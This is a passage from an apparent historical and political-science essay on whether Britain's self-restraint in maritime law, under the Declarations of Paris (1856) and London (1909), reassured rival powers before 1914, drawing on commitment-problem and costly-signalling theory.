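# Did British legal self-restraint at sea reassure rival powers before 1914?

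## The limits Britain accepted at sea and how firmly they bound it

Before 1914 Britain, the strongest naval power of the age, signed two international agreements that limited what its navy could do to merchant shipping in wartime. Seven European states signed the Declaration of Paris in April 1856, while negotiating the peace after the Crimean War, which Britain and France had fought against Russia. Almost every other state eventually joined it. Ten naval powers signed the Declaration of London in 1909, but no state ever ratified it.

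Britain's possible enemies in those years were France, Russia, the United States and, towards the end, Germany. All of them traded by sea, and none had a navy to match Britain's, so a British promise to leave part of their trade alone mattered to them if they believed it. Such a promise might reassure a weaker state by leading it to think that the stronger one would not use its strength against it.

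Britain made these promises in legal terms. A belligerent is a state at war, and a neutral is one that stays out of the war and wants to go on trading. Belligerent rights are what a belligerent may lawfully do to ships and cargoes. Most of these rights can be explained with the example of a single cargo.

### One cargo, three routes

Suppose Britain and Germany are at war and a ship is carrying grain from New York to Hamburg. Under the right of search, a British cruiser may stop the ship and send an officer aboard to read its papers and look in the hold. If he finds a ground for capture, he sends the ship to a British port, where a prize court (a national court that judges such cases) decides whether the captor may keep the ship or the cargo.

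If the ship is German, she can be lawfully captured for her flag alone, and so can any German-owned grain aboard. Grain that still belongs to the American shipper is neutral property, and the great naval powers had long disagreed about whether a captor could keep it. According to *Trade in War*, a study of commerce between enemies, French captors kept everything they found under an enemy flag, whoever owned it, while British captors gave neutral goods back.

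The two traditions were reversed when the same grain was on a Norwegian ship. The French let enemy goods pass under a neutral flag, while the British took German-owned grain out of the neutral ship. A captor could also seize the grain on two other grounds, whoever owned it.

One limit concerned contraband, meaning goods that a belligerent may seize on their way to its enemy. Absolute contraband, such as guns and uniforms, is for military use. Conditional contraband, such as food and coal, may serve either civilians or armed forces, so the captor has to show who will receive it. The historian Gabriela Frei reports in *Great Britain, Contraband and Future Maritime Conflict (1885–1916)* (2013) that Britain's prize manual of 1888 made this distinction. But belligerents wrote their own contraband lists, usually at the outbreak of a war, and neutrals then disputed what was on them.

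The other ground for capture was blockade. If British warships closed off the German coast, they could legally capture any ship that tried to get through, whatever its cargo.

If the Norwegian ship instead unloads at Rotterdam, in the neutral Netherlands, and trains take the grain on to Hamburg, she never goes near a blockaded coast. To capture her, a British officer must argue, under the prize-law doctrine of "continuous voyage", that Rotterdam was only a stop on the way to Germany. Frei's example is the *Springbok*, a British ship that a US cruiser seized during the American Civil War as she sailed for the neutral port of Nassau in the Bahamas. The US Supreme Court held that her cargo was really going on to a blockaded Confederate port. Railways made such onward traffic easier and its final destination harder to prove.

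Privateering was the practice of licensing private shipowners, through letters of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. It allowed a country with many merchant ships but few cruisers to improvise a navy for attacking trade.

### The bargain of 1856

The ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, the text as the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes it, takes up about a page. Its substance is four rules:

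1. Privateering is abolished.
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods, except contraband, are safe under an enemy flag.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, which means that enough ships keep it up "really to prevent access to the coast of the enemy".

Britain gave up the most under rule 2. Its captors could no longer take grain from the Norwegian ship merely because a German owned it. Rule 3 changed little for Britain, since its captors already spared neutral goods. Rule 4 banned blockades that existed only on paper, but the signatories left open how many ships a blockade needed and how close to the coast they had to be. Britain kept the right to capture enemy merchant ships, the right of search, and the right to impose real blockades. It also kept a large loophole, because the signatories did not define contraband and a belligerent could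 still claim grain by putting it on its contraband list.

Britain had first made the concession on neutral flags as an expedient for one war. In the spring of 1854, according to *Trade in War*, the Baltic ice melted late, and goods that French merchants had already paid for were stranded in Russian ports. France needed neutral ships to fetch them, so it persuaded Britain to let Russian goods pass under neutral flags. In return, France gave up seizing neutral goods on enemy ships and accepted a strict blockade of Russian ports. Both governments also agreed not to issue letters of marque.

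Jan Martin Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, calls the Declaration a package deal in which Britain permanently conceded broader neutral rights in return for the abolition of privateering. The deal was aimed at the United States. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, explains Britain's strategic worry. Britain and the United States had the world's two largest merchant fleets. The American navy was small and weak, but American merchant ships could easily be converted into privateers, and British trade was spread across every ocean.

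The order of events supports this account. American governments had pressed for decades for the rule that neutral ships make their cargoes free, and in 1854 Secretary of State William Marcy asked Britain and France to make it permanent, but he refused to consider a total ban on privateering. By early 1856 war between Britain and the United States looked close. According to Lemnitzer (2014) in *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*, this prospect persuaded the British cabinet to consider a permanent treaty on neutral rights if the Americans would accept a ban on privateering as part of it. Britain told France of the idea, and France turned it into a multilateral treaty at the peace congress. The signatories then resolved that a state had to accept all four rules or none, so Washington could not take the neutral rights and keep its privateers.

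Marcy went further, offering to give up American privateering if everyone accepted the immunity of private property, meaning that privately owned enemy ships and cargoes other than contraband would be free from capture at sea. That would have removed most of the Royal Navy's means of attacking an enemy's trade, apart from blockade. The amendment failed, and the United States never joined.

Sir Francis Piggott (1919), in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, called the Declaration a blunder in which Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary who signed it, surrendered both privateering and the seizure of enemy goods "in return for nothing at all". Piggott was a lawyer arguing, just after the First World War, that Britain should rethink such rules. His own footnote contains evidence against his view, a memorandum he learned of after his text was in type. In it, Clarendon advised Portugal to grant the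 Americans their neutral-flag rule only if they stopped issuing letters of marque, so he evidently meant to trade the rule for an end to privateering. The United States never signed the Declaration, but Lemnitzer argues that it ended privateering anyway by closing most of the world's ports to privateers.

If Lemnitzer is right, Britain made its first promise to limit its own navy in exchange for the removal of another country's cheapest weapon, not to reassure a rival.

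### What London would have added

In 1907 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to create an International Prize Court. Its judges would have to apply the generally recognised rules of prize law, but on several points there were none. Britain therefore invited the main sea powers to London to draw up these rules, according to the summary in *London Declaration on the Laws of Naval War, 1909* (1909) on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

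The articles in the ICRC's *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909) would have made the Hamburg grain considerably harder to seize lawfully. They treated food as conditional contraband, which a captor could take only on showing that it was going to the enemy's armed forces or to a government department. The law would presume such a destination if the consignee was an enemy authority or a known government contractor, or if the cargo was bound for a fortified place or a military base. Otherwise it would presume the cargo innocent, including grain for Hamburg's bakers, though there was still room to argue about which ports counted as bases.

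The Rotterdam route became even safer because conditional contraband could not be captured if the ship was to unload it in a neutral port on the way. The ship's papers were conclusive proof of where she would unload unless she was clearly off her course. The doctrine of continuous voyage still applied to absolute contraband, so a captor could seize rifles bound for Germany through Rotterdam. It also applied to conditional contraband if the enemy had no coast, but Germany had a coast.

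British, American and Japanese practice had allowed a captor to take a ship bound for a blockaded port anywhere on her voyage. Under the London rules, a captor could take her only within the area where the blockading warships were operating. Those warships could not bar access to neutral ports, and a ship on her way to an unblockaded port could not be captured for breach of blockade, wherever her cargo might end up. The delegates also drew up a list of goods that no belligerent could declare contraband, including raw cotton, rubber, metallic ores and nitrates for agricultural use.

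The British government needed an Act of Parliament to bring the new court into British law, but on 12 December 1911 the House of Lords rejected its Naval Prize Bill by 145 votes to 53, as The Spectator (1911) reported. No signatory ratified the Declaration. Britain and the other belligerents agreed in August 1914 to follow it in principle, but according to Frei, Britain altered it within weeks, later treated wheat and flour as absolute contraband, and formally withdrew in July 1916.

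### How binding each promise was

The British undertakings differed a great deal in legal strength.

| Commitment | Status | Whom it bound | Way out | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration to neutrals, 1854 | In force for the Crimean War | Britain and France, each by its own statement | Ended with the war | Each state's own prize court |
| Declaration of Paris, 1856 | In force from signature | Members towards other members | None provided | National prize courts; neutrals, by protest, closed ports or force |
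| Declaration of London, 1909 | Signed, never ratified | Nobody; after ratification, members in wars where every belligerent was a member | After twelve years, with a year's notice | The planned International Prize Court, which never came into being |
| Adoption of the London rules, 1914 | Britain's own wartime order | Britain, for as long as it chose | At any time | No outside body |

The Paris rules were the firmest of these limits, but the Declaration's terms bound only the states that joined it, and only towards one another. Piggott reasoned that if Britain fought Germany, a Norwegian ship could carry German grain freely because all three states were members. Britain had promised the United States nothing, however, so he concluded that Germany lost the protection of the rule whenever it used an American ship. If Britain fought the United States, he thought that even neutral ships from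 member states could not protect American goods.

This strict reading comes from a man who disliked the treaty, and it mattered less in practice as more states joined. The American government also announced in 1861 and again in 1898 that it would respect the rules during the war it was then fighting. The summary in lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* counts 65 parties and says that lawyers later came to regard the rules as part of general international law. Lemnitzer (2022) likewise argues in *How Instant and Universal International Law Is Born and How It Dies* that the Declaration became universal despite American opposition.

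The Declaration of Paris included no procedure for withdrawal. This can be read as a sign of permanence, since a member had no agreed way to leave, or as a weakness, since a belligerent that wanted to be free of the rules had no notice period to wait out. *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'*, Lemnitzer's (2014) chapter on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, suggests by its title that withdrawal was a real possibility by then.

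The limits were weakest in their enforcement. British prize courts were the first to judge British captures, and Piggott doubted that the Declaration had secure legal force even there. France had promulgated it by imperial decree, so French courts had to apply it as law. Britain had only printed it in a parliamentary paper, which in his opinion a court could not accept as proof of a treaty. Even if a court had accepted it, an old rule of procedure denied enemy subjects standing to plead.

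That left enforcement to the neutrals. They could easily enforce the ban on privateering by closing their ports to privateers, but to make Britain respect a neutral flag they had to threaten it with serious consequences. Sweden's foreign minister understood this in December 1853, when he told the British envoy that Britain would be at war with the United States within six months if it rejected the neutral-flag rule. The rule's value to a small neutral therefore depended largely on whether a large neutral would object to Britain breaking it.

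The London rules would have been tighter in one respect, because a member could not leave for twelve years. Hansard (1911), the official record of Parliament, shows that opponents in the House of Commons cited this in a June 1911 amendment to stop the bill. The rules would have been looser in another respect, because members had to observe them toward each other only in a war in which every belligerent was a member.

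None of that took effect, because signing did not commit Britain. Hansard's *Declaration of London* records a Foreign Office minister confirming that British adhesion would become final on ratification. Days before the vote in the Lords, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was still saying that the bill did not oblige Britain to ratify and that it could hold back if others did, according to a cable in the New Zealand Times' *Naval Prize Bill* (1911). In July 1914 a German or American official could cite the Paris rules against Britain as existing law, but the London rules only as evidence of what British delegates had once been willing to sign.

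### What Britain gained

These rules restricted Britain in wartime but benefited it when it was neutral. Between the Crimean War and 1914 it was usually at peace while others fought, and Frei names the Boer War of 1899–1902 as the exception. Britain was also one of the world's leading trading nations and depended on imported food. When two other states went to war, the Paris rules protected British ships carrying their goods and British goods in their ships, and a narrow definition of contraband protected more of this trade.

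Ministers also worried about precedent. When France declared rice contraband during its war with China in 1885, Britain protested, although no British ship was seized. Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, explained that a country that fed its people from abroad would need neutrals to be free to bring it provisions if it went to war itself.

By 1907 British officials were willing to go further than either Declaration. A government committee preparing for the Hague conference proposed abolishing contraband altogether. Sir George Clarke, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence (the cabinet's advisory body on war planning), supplied the reasoning. Abolition would make little difference to Britain as a belligerent, because a blockaded island would be at the enemy's mercy whatever the law of contraband was, and an island the enemy could not blockade would get what it needed anyway. As a neutral,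 Britain would gain, because continental states could move contraband overland and Britain could not.

His committee had already concluded in 1904 that Britain gained little from searching neutral ships when it was at war. Sea pressure on a continental state seemed much less effective than it had been, and the searches risked a quarrel with powerful neutrals. Abolishing such searches would also have left blockade as the only way to stop neutral trade, and only a large navy could maintain a blockade.

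Opponents of the Declaration of London valued these rights more highly. They feared that it would take away weapons Britain would want in a major war, and the government's conduct after August 1914 suggests that they had a point. But the official reasoning makes it hard to treat these agreements as gestures of restraint. A foreign observer who followed it could expect Britain to defend neutral trade while it was neutral, but had much less reason to expect this when Britain was fighting for its survival. Grey saw part of the problem and told his delegates not to take the lead on contraband in 1907, because such a novel proposal might arouse more suspicion in one of Britain's European neighbours if it came from Britain than if it came from a power that nobody regarded as a rival.

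Whether British self-restraint worked on such rivals depends on three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether rival governments believed that Britain would keep its word when it was itself at war. Private war plans are a better guide to this than speeches, because diplomats had reasons to flatter or to complain. The second is whether governments that believed it armed less as a result. A government might trust the neutral-flag rule completely and still build battleships to defend its coast or win colonies, or it might build fewer because it had run out of money. The third is whether belief made governments less hostile, meaning slower to threaten Britain or to join its enemies in a crisis. Fleet size is a poor measure of this, because a state can cut its fleet and stay hostile, or build a large one against somebody else.

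## Theory: when a stronger power's promise should reassure

A promise about conduct in war is tested only in war, when its maker gains most by breaking it. Britain gave up little in 1909 by agreeing that grain could reach Hamburg through Rotterdam. But in a war between Britain and Germany, every such cargo would help Germany hold out, and the temptation to stop it would grow as the war went on. A German official who read the promise in peacetime had to guess what a later British cabinet would do under that pressure.

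Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon explains it with two gunslingers in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk an open gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a bargain to leave each other alone, neither can trust the other to keep it. They distrust each other because each has a reason to break the bargain, not because they misunderstand each other.

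Fearon also gives an example from before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once its army had grown. Russia might have wished to promise moderation to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger, it would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy because Austria would have had to put up with it.

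Powell (2006) warned that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all that explains nothing if the cases it covers share only the lack of an enforcer. In the law of the sea, the specific mechanism is that a belligerent will keep a rule as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The gain rises with the stakes of the war and with the enemy's dependence on seaborne trade. The losses come mainly from the response of neutrals, since an enemy already at war can add little beyond reprisals. The same British government might therefore break a rule in a major war that it would keep in a small one.

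Further assurances do not solve the problem. Fearon shows that if a speaker risks nothing by making a statement, a rational listener learns nothing from it, because the speaker will say whatever gets the best response. Britain would have liked Germany to feel safe and build fewer ships whether or not it planned to cut off German trade, so it would have made the same promise either way. Governments of the time reasoned like this about threats. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian warnings that Russia would fight had little effect in Berlin.

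### Tying hands and sinking costs

If words alone are worth so little, a state has to attach a cost to them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can tie his hands by creating a cost that he will bear only if he breaks his word, such as the anger of voters. Or he can sink costs by bearing them immediately, whatever happens later, such as by mobilising troops. Both are costly signals, meaning acts that a state with other intentions would find too costly to imitate. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, which imposes no cost on a leader who keeps his word.

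The main objection is that real signals seldom fit just one of the two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but also improves a state's chances if it fights, and so changes what it will want to do later. When the model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Fearon himself considered it a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not hold in every real case.

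A treaty like the Declaration of Paris is mostly an attempt to tie hands. It did not require Britain to give up any warships, so almost the whole burden would fall on a later government that broke it. That raises the question of who would punish such a government. Fearon was thinking mainly of threats, where a leader who backs down looks weak at home. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this domestic penalty works badly for promises of restraint, since hawkish voters have little reason to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival. He cites experiments in which the public penalty for breaking an assurance was weaker than for breaking a threat, or absent. Opponents of the Declaration of London had complained that it would let Britain stop too little of an enemy's food, and it is hard to imagine British voters in a great war turning on a cabinet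 for stopping too much.

Foreign audiences might be better at holding a state to its word. In Yoder's account, allies could punish a state for breaking a promise to a third party, but only if they disapprove of the breach, matter to that state and can credibly threaten to leave it. In maritime law, the corresponding audience is neutral states, and only the powerful ones could do much to punish Britain.

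Tied hands also weaken with time. Yoder quotes Fearon's own doubt about projecting them into "an uncertain and distant future against unknown adversaries", a description that fits the Declaration of Paris fairly well. Its signatories in 1856 were thinking of Russia and the United States, but 58 years later it had to bind a cabinet at war with a German Empire that had not existed when it was signed.

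To sink costs, Britain would have had to do something like scrap the cruisers it needed to stop merchant ships. Even then, the size of the sacrifice would have mattered. In the controlled experiments in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), large sunk costs and large tied-hands costs made a signal more believable than a free one, but small ones did not. Small costs did help when they were what Quek calls reducible costs, which a state incurs at once but can recover by doing what it said it would. Defensive weapons are a plausible example, because a state that really means to stand its ground gets some use out of them. A state that promises restraint can seldom recover its costs in this way.

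### Reassurance through risk

Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to mistrust between states. In models of this kind, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, an untrustworthy state prefers to take advantage, and neither knows which kind it faces. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. One of them makes a gesture that would harm it if the other exploited it. An untrustworthy state values cooperation less and so tends not to take that risk, which makes the gesture some evidence of trustworthiness. The two can then move on to larger matters. Kydd developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and applied it to the Cold War.

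Offensive realists reject this conclusion. They argue that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it, although the players did not risk starvation or defeat if they trusted the wrong person.

Yoder's later objections are more useful here because he accepts that reassurance can work and asks when it becomes difficult. One difficulty is that convincing gestures are often dangerous even for honest states. A peaceful Britain that cut its fleet to calm Germany would have exposed itself to France and Russia. It might well have refused to make the cuts, so Germany could not have taken a refusal as proof of bad intentions.

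A rival may also not know which interest lies behind a friendly act. Britain profited from neutral rights whenever it was neutral, so both opportunistic and honest British leaders would have wanted those rules in peacetime. Agreeing to them was therefore weak evidence of honesty.

Yoder also thinks that reassurance is hardest for a rising state, because it has reason to behave well until it is strong. This applies less to Britain, which was already the leading naval power and had a long record for others to judge. But he adds that a state has a motive to reassure only if the other side can otherwise harm it. In 1856 the United States could do so with its privateers, and Britain bargained over them. Whether other rivals could harm Britain depended largely on their fleets and allies.

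### Binding the strong

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a leading state a more ambitious reason to accept limits. The book studies how the winners of major wars built new international orders in 1815, 1919 and 1945 and after the Cold War. Weaker states fear that a dominant power will exploit them or abandon them. If it ties itself into institutions that make its power less arbitrary, they have less reason to resist and may consent to its leadership. Talbert (2019), in a review also titled *After Victory*, calls this a paradox because the winners had the most success when they limited their own power.

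Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the work as a first step but doubted its central idea, that institutions can bind. One reason for doubt is that a state strong enough to need binding may also be strong enough to leave, in which case the institution lasts only as long as the state finds it convenient. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited the theory in light of later events, including the Iraq War, which the United States began in 2003 without UN Security Council authorization.

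The British case fits Ikenberry's account only in part. The Declaration of Paris came out of a peace congress after a victory, but it created no institution that could restrain the Royal Navy. The International Prize Court could have restrained it, because foreign judges would have been able to review British captures. If Ikenberry is right, the court should have reassured rivals more than any list of rules, and its failure should have reduced their trust in Britain.

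### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much signing a treaty could reassure a rival. Suppose the stronger power has 100 possible leaders, 50 trustworthy and 50 opportunists. The rival cannot tell them apart, so it sees a 50% chance that the leader it faces is trustworthy. Trustworthy leaders always sign the treaty. Assume for now that they also always keep it, that opportunists always break it in a great war, and that such a war is coming.

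If signing requires little sacrifice, 90% of the opportunists sign too. Only 50 of the 95 signatories are then honest, so the rival's trust in a signatory rises only from 50% to about 53%. If signing requires a large sacrifice and only 20% of the opportunists sign, 50 of the 60 signatories are honest, so trust rises to about 83%.

Now suppose a breach would cost the rival 100 in lost trade, and a fleet that could prevent the whole loss would cost 30. Arming pays if the chance of a breach is above 30%. That chance is about 47% after the cheap signature, so the rival arms, and about 17% after the costly signature, so it does not.

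This result depends on the assumption that a trustworthy leader never breaks his word. Suppose instead that even trustworthy leaders break their word in 20% of great wars. Of the 60 leaders who signed the costly treaty, the 10 opportunists will break it, and so will 10 of the 50 trustworthy leaders. The chance of a breach doubles to 33%, so the rival decides to arm after all.

| | Cheap signature | Costly signature |
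|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who sign | 90% | 20% |
| Rival's trust after signing | 53% | 83% |
| Chance of breach if trustworthy leaders never break their word | 47%: rival arms | 17%: rival does not arm |
| Chance of breach if they break it in 20% of great wars | 58%: rival arms | 33%: rival arms |

In the costly case, it makes sense for the rival to build ships if honest leaders break their word in more than 16% of great wars. So a government could be fairly sure that British ministers were honourable and still sensibly build ships against Britain.

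Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models a general version of this problem. A state decides whether to join an institution, a second state decides whether to cooperate with the first, and the first then keeps its word or reneges. If joining imposes little burden, unreliable states join too and cheat some of their partners. If the burden is moderate, only reliable states join, and if it is very high, nobody does. The second state cooperates when the probability that its partner is reliable exceeds *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is its gain from successful cooperation and *d* is its loss if the other side reneges. In the example, not arming leaves the rival 30 better off if the promise holds and 70 worse off if it fails, so the rival must be more than 70% confident that the promise will hold.

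Martin also allows for punishment for reneging. A reliable state keeps its word as long as cooperation is worth more to it than the profit from reneging minus the penalty. A great war raises that profit. If the profit rises far enough and the penalty stays the same, reliable states renege too, which produces the 20% in the example.

Martin cites a finding by Brett Ashley Leeds that actual allies fail to honour their commitments in war about 25% of the time. This figure covers reliable and unreliable allies together, so the comparable figure in the example is 33%, not 20%. A rate of 25% would leave the rival just under its threshold. But Leeds's finding is about promises to help a friend, and there is little reason to expect states to keep promises to spare an enemy as often.

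The rival's own costs and benefits matter just as much. If the fleet is worth 15 to it for other purposes, such as colonies or coastal defence, the net cost falls to 15 and it builds even when it puts the chance of a breach at 17%. If the fleet would save only half the trade, or if war is only half as likely, building is worthwhile only when the rival puts that chance above 60%. It then builds nothing in any of the four cases, even where it trusts the promise least. We can therefore infer very little from shipbuilding figures alone about whether a rival believed the promise.

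### Four hypotheses

There are four plausible accounts of how rivals took the British promises:

1. The law reassured them. They came to think a breach unlikely, and they armed less or became less hostile as a result.
2. They discounted the law, giving it little weight because Britain could break or withdraw its promise when it mattered.
3. They believed it, but they armed for other reasons.
4. They believed it only where Britain's own interest or a powerful neutral stood behind it.

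Each leads to different expectations about what rival officials said, what they planned in private, how states behaved in wars and crises, and what rivals built.

| | Statements | Private plans | Conduct | Shipbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law reassured | Officials welcome the rules, in private as well as in public | Neutral ships keep trade going in a war with Britain | Rivals are slower to threaten Britain or join its enemies | Slows after a promise and picks up if the promise collapses |
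| The law was discounted | Praise or complaint in public, doubt in private | Britain stops neutral trade too, so planners turn to stockpiles and overland routes | Rivals act in a crisis as if there were no rules | No change after a promise; fear for trade remains a reason to build |
| Believed, but arming had other causes | Officials trust the rules and defend the fleet on other grounds | Neutral ships keep trade going | Rivals rely on the rules, but their hostility follows other quarrels | Follows budgets, colonies, prestige or other enemies |
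| Believed only with backing | Officials ask what Britain gains and what neutrals will do | Assumptions change with the list of neutrals | Britain gives way to strong neutrals more than to weak ones, and rivals court the strong | Continues against wars in which no strong neutral would help |

Public praise for the rules is compatible with all four, because a government that expected Britain to cheat still had good reason to hold it to its word. Britain's good behaviour in small wars is equally weak evidence, because an honest state and an opportunist would both have kept the rules when there was little to gain by breaking them.

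Continued shipbuilding counts against the first hypothesis, though not conclusively, since a rival might have built even more without the promise. It doesn't help distinguish between the other three. A fall in shipbuilding would be evidence of reassurance only if it came soon after a British promise, the rival's funds and the other threats it faced stayed much the same, and its officials gave the promise as a reason. Besides building ships, a state that feared Britain could look for allies against it.

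If naval staffs privately expected Britain to seize neutral cargoes whatever it had signed, they did not believe its promise. But memoranda that ministers would read may not show what officers expected, because those who wanted a bigger budget had a motive to describe Britain as lawless.

A plan that relied on neutral ships would rule out discounting but fit the other three hypotheses equally well. The next question is why the planners expected those ships to get through. If they trusted the treaty itself, they should have made the same assumption for a war in which the United States was hostile or only small states were neutral. If they were counting on American anger to restrain the Royal Navy, they should have dropped the assumption when planning for such a war.

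## What rival governments said in public and in negotiation

Diplomats had many reasons to welcome a British promise even if they didn't believe it. Their negotiations are better evidence of what they believed than their speeches, because a state at a conference usually has to give something up to get a rule it wants. But states in very different positions can make the same demand. A neutral that exported cotton and a likely enemy of Britain that imported it would both want cotton to be free from capture. If Britain seized it anyway, the neutral could retaliate, but the enemy would already be at war with Britain.

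### Paris, 1856

France had the most to celebrate in 1856, because the Declaration of Paris made permanent the wartime compromise it had worked out with Britain two years before. Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, the foreign minister at the time of that compromise, later wrote with satisfaction that it now stood under the authority of the law of nations. His successor, Count Walewski, reported to Napoleon III that almost every state in Europe and America had made the principles part of its international law. Both men, whom Piggott quotes, were praising French diplomacy, and Walewski was addressing the emperor he served. Neither statement is about whether Britain would respect neutral ships in a war against France.

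In London, Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, was trying to keep the commitment narrow. Three days before the signing, he objected in a despatch that a few states could not change the law of nations by declaration. He thought it would be dangerous for Britain to admit that they could, because others might later use the precedent to establish doctrines Britain disliked. He also wanted it recorded that the rules would not apply to states that stayed outside, and the signatories adopted this limit. French ministers were therefore presenting the rules as general law, while Palmerston regarded them as a contract between the states that joined.

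Russia and Prussia did not need to trust Britain to find the Declaration attractive, since both had more to gain from safe neutral ships than from a right to stop them. Russia signed after losing a war in which British and French warships had blockaded its ports, but it had an interest in protecting neutral ships well before the peace congress. In November 1853 the king of Sweden told the French minister in Stockholm that he took Russian support for the neutral-flag rule for granted, and in 1854 Russia signed a convention on neutrals with the United States. Prussia had stayed neutral during the war, and Russian trade had continued overland through its territory. Prussia later wrote the Declaration's rules into its own law, and in 1870 it told Britain that this made any further assurance unnecessary.

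The Declaration's terms explain the American refusal to sign better than distrust of Britain does, even though the refusal might look like the clearest case of it. In a war with Britain, the Declaration would have protected American cargoes in neutral ships but not the large American merchant fleet. It also required the United States to give up the privateers that Washington counted on to do similar damage to British trade. Washington could have fully believed the British promise and still rejected those terms.

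Marcy's counter-offer implies some confidence in Britain. He proposed to give up privateering if private property at sea were made immune from capture, and he had little reason to want that bargain if he thought the Royal Navy would ignore the immunity once war came. But he may have expected Britain to refuse, or planned to license privateers again if it broke the agreement.

In 1861, while the Confederacy was licensing privateers against Northern ships, the Union government changed its position and offered to adopt the Declaration's rules through separate conventions with Britain and France. Lord John Russell, the British foreign secretary, was willing but attached a condition, which the Americans rejected. Privateering now threatened the Americans' own trade, which could explain their offer even if their opinion of British reliability had not changed since 1856.

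### The Hague, 1907

At the second Hague peace conference the United States again proposed making private property at sea immune from capture. A press cable in the Auckland Star's *Private Property and Immunity* (1907) listed the committee vote by country. Twenty governments supported the proposal, including Germany, Austria and Italy. Eleven voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Chile abstained and eleven delegations were absent, so even with the American vote the proposal fell just short of the absolute majority it needed.

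Of Germany, France and Russia, only Germany voted for immunity, although it would have ended Britain's right to capture the merchant ships of all three. Fear of the Royal Navy therefore does not explain the split. France had settled its colonial quarrels with Britain in the entente of 1904, and Russia was negotiating a similar settlement. Both could probably imagine capturing German ships more easily than losing their own to Britain.

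The Russian delegate, the jurist Fyodor Martens, argued that merchants would profit from war if the conference abolished privateering. Most states had given up privateering half a century earlier, so the cable reporting this presumably garbled an argument about the capture of merchant ships. Either way, his objection concerned the effects of immunity from capture in any war and did not depend on whether Britain could be trusted.

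Germany's vote is harder to interpret. Germany stood to gain from immunity because its merchant fleet would have been exposed in a war with Britain. But its delegates insisted, as the British did, that the conference settle the rules on contraband and blockade before it abolished capture. Even with immunity, a British cruiser could have taken German-owned grain bound for Hamburg as contraband or for breach of blockade.

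German delegates probably thought that immunity would be worth little with those gaps left open. This was a reasonable worry about what Britain could do lawfully, and it does not show that they expected Britain to break the rule. The vote also committed Germany to little, because immunity could not work without Britain, which opposed it.

Official positions did not always match naval opinion. According to *International Law and the Theory of War*, the US government had proposed immunity for private property at sea, but the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan thought it threatened the existence of economic warfare.

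Britain brought a different proposal to The Hague, the abolition of contraband. Frei reports that the Attorney-General, Sir John Walton, chaired the committee that drew it up, and that the Director of Naval Intelligence and senior Foreign Office officials sat on it. The cabinet was sceptical. Grey warned Sir Edward Fry, the head of the British delegation, in a private letter of 12 June 1907 that the plan "may arouse more suspicion" in a European neighbour if Britain took the lead.

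The letter is good evidence of what the foreign secretary expected, since he was writing in confidence to his own delegate. He assumed that a rival would judge a rule partly by who proposed it, and would look for a hidden advantage in a generous offer from the strongest naval power. The plan did contain such an advantage, since it favoured the navy best able to keep up a blockade.

But the letter records a British guess about another government's thinking, so it is not direct evidence of what anyone in Berlin believed. In the passage Frei quotes, Grey does not name the neighbour, although Germany is the obvious candidate. He may also have found the expected suspicion a convenient reason to hold back a plan his colleagues doubted.

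Despite Grey's caution, the British delegate Lord Reay put the proposal to the conference. He argued that railways, larger merchant ships and the growing range of goods that armies and fleets needed had made the old rules useless. According to Frei, the conference turned it down because no state wanted to limit its own right of search and capture. The rejection is compatible with the suspicion Grey had predicted, but a continental state without that suspicion might still want to stop guns from reaching its enemy by sea in wartime.

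### London, 1908–09

*The Declaration of London* (Scott, 1919) collects the official papers of the conference that produced the London rules. The sessions were confidential, and delegates did much of the bargaining in committee without formal minutes. The British thought this had made the talks franker. The British report seldom names the governments that pressed a demand, so American aims are the easiest to trace.

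Elihu Root, the US secretary of state, told his delegates to offer the American Naval War Code of 1900 as a basis for discussion. The United States had already imposed these rules on its own navy, but revoked the code in 1904 because, Root explained, many of the rules would have put American forces at a disadvantage against navies not bound by them. The US government evidently did not expect other powers to match its restraint without a treaty.

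On blockade, the Americans wanted more freedom for belligerents than some other delegations did. Several states proposed letting warships capture blockade-runners only within a very small area. The American delegates wanted the commander of the blockade to set the limit, up to 1,000 miles. They reasoned that ships ran blockades at night, and that a ship making thirty knots could travel 480 miles in sixteen hours of darkness. The conference limited capture to the area where the blockading warships were operating, but set no distance. A government chiefly worried about a British blockade would hardly have argued for such a wide zone.

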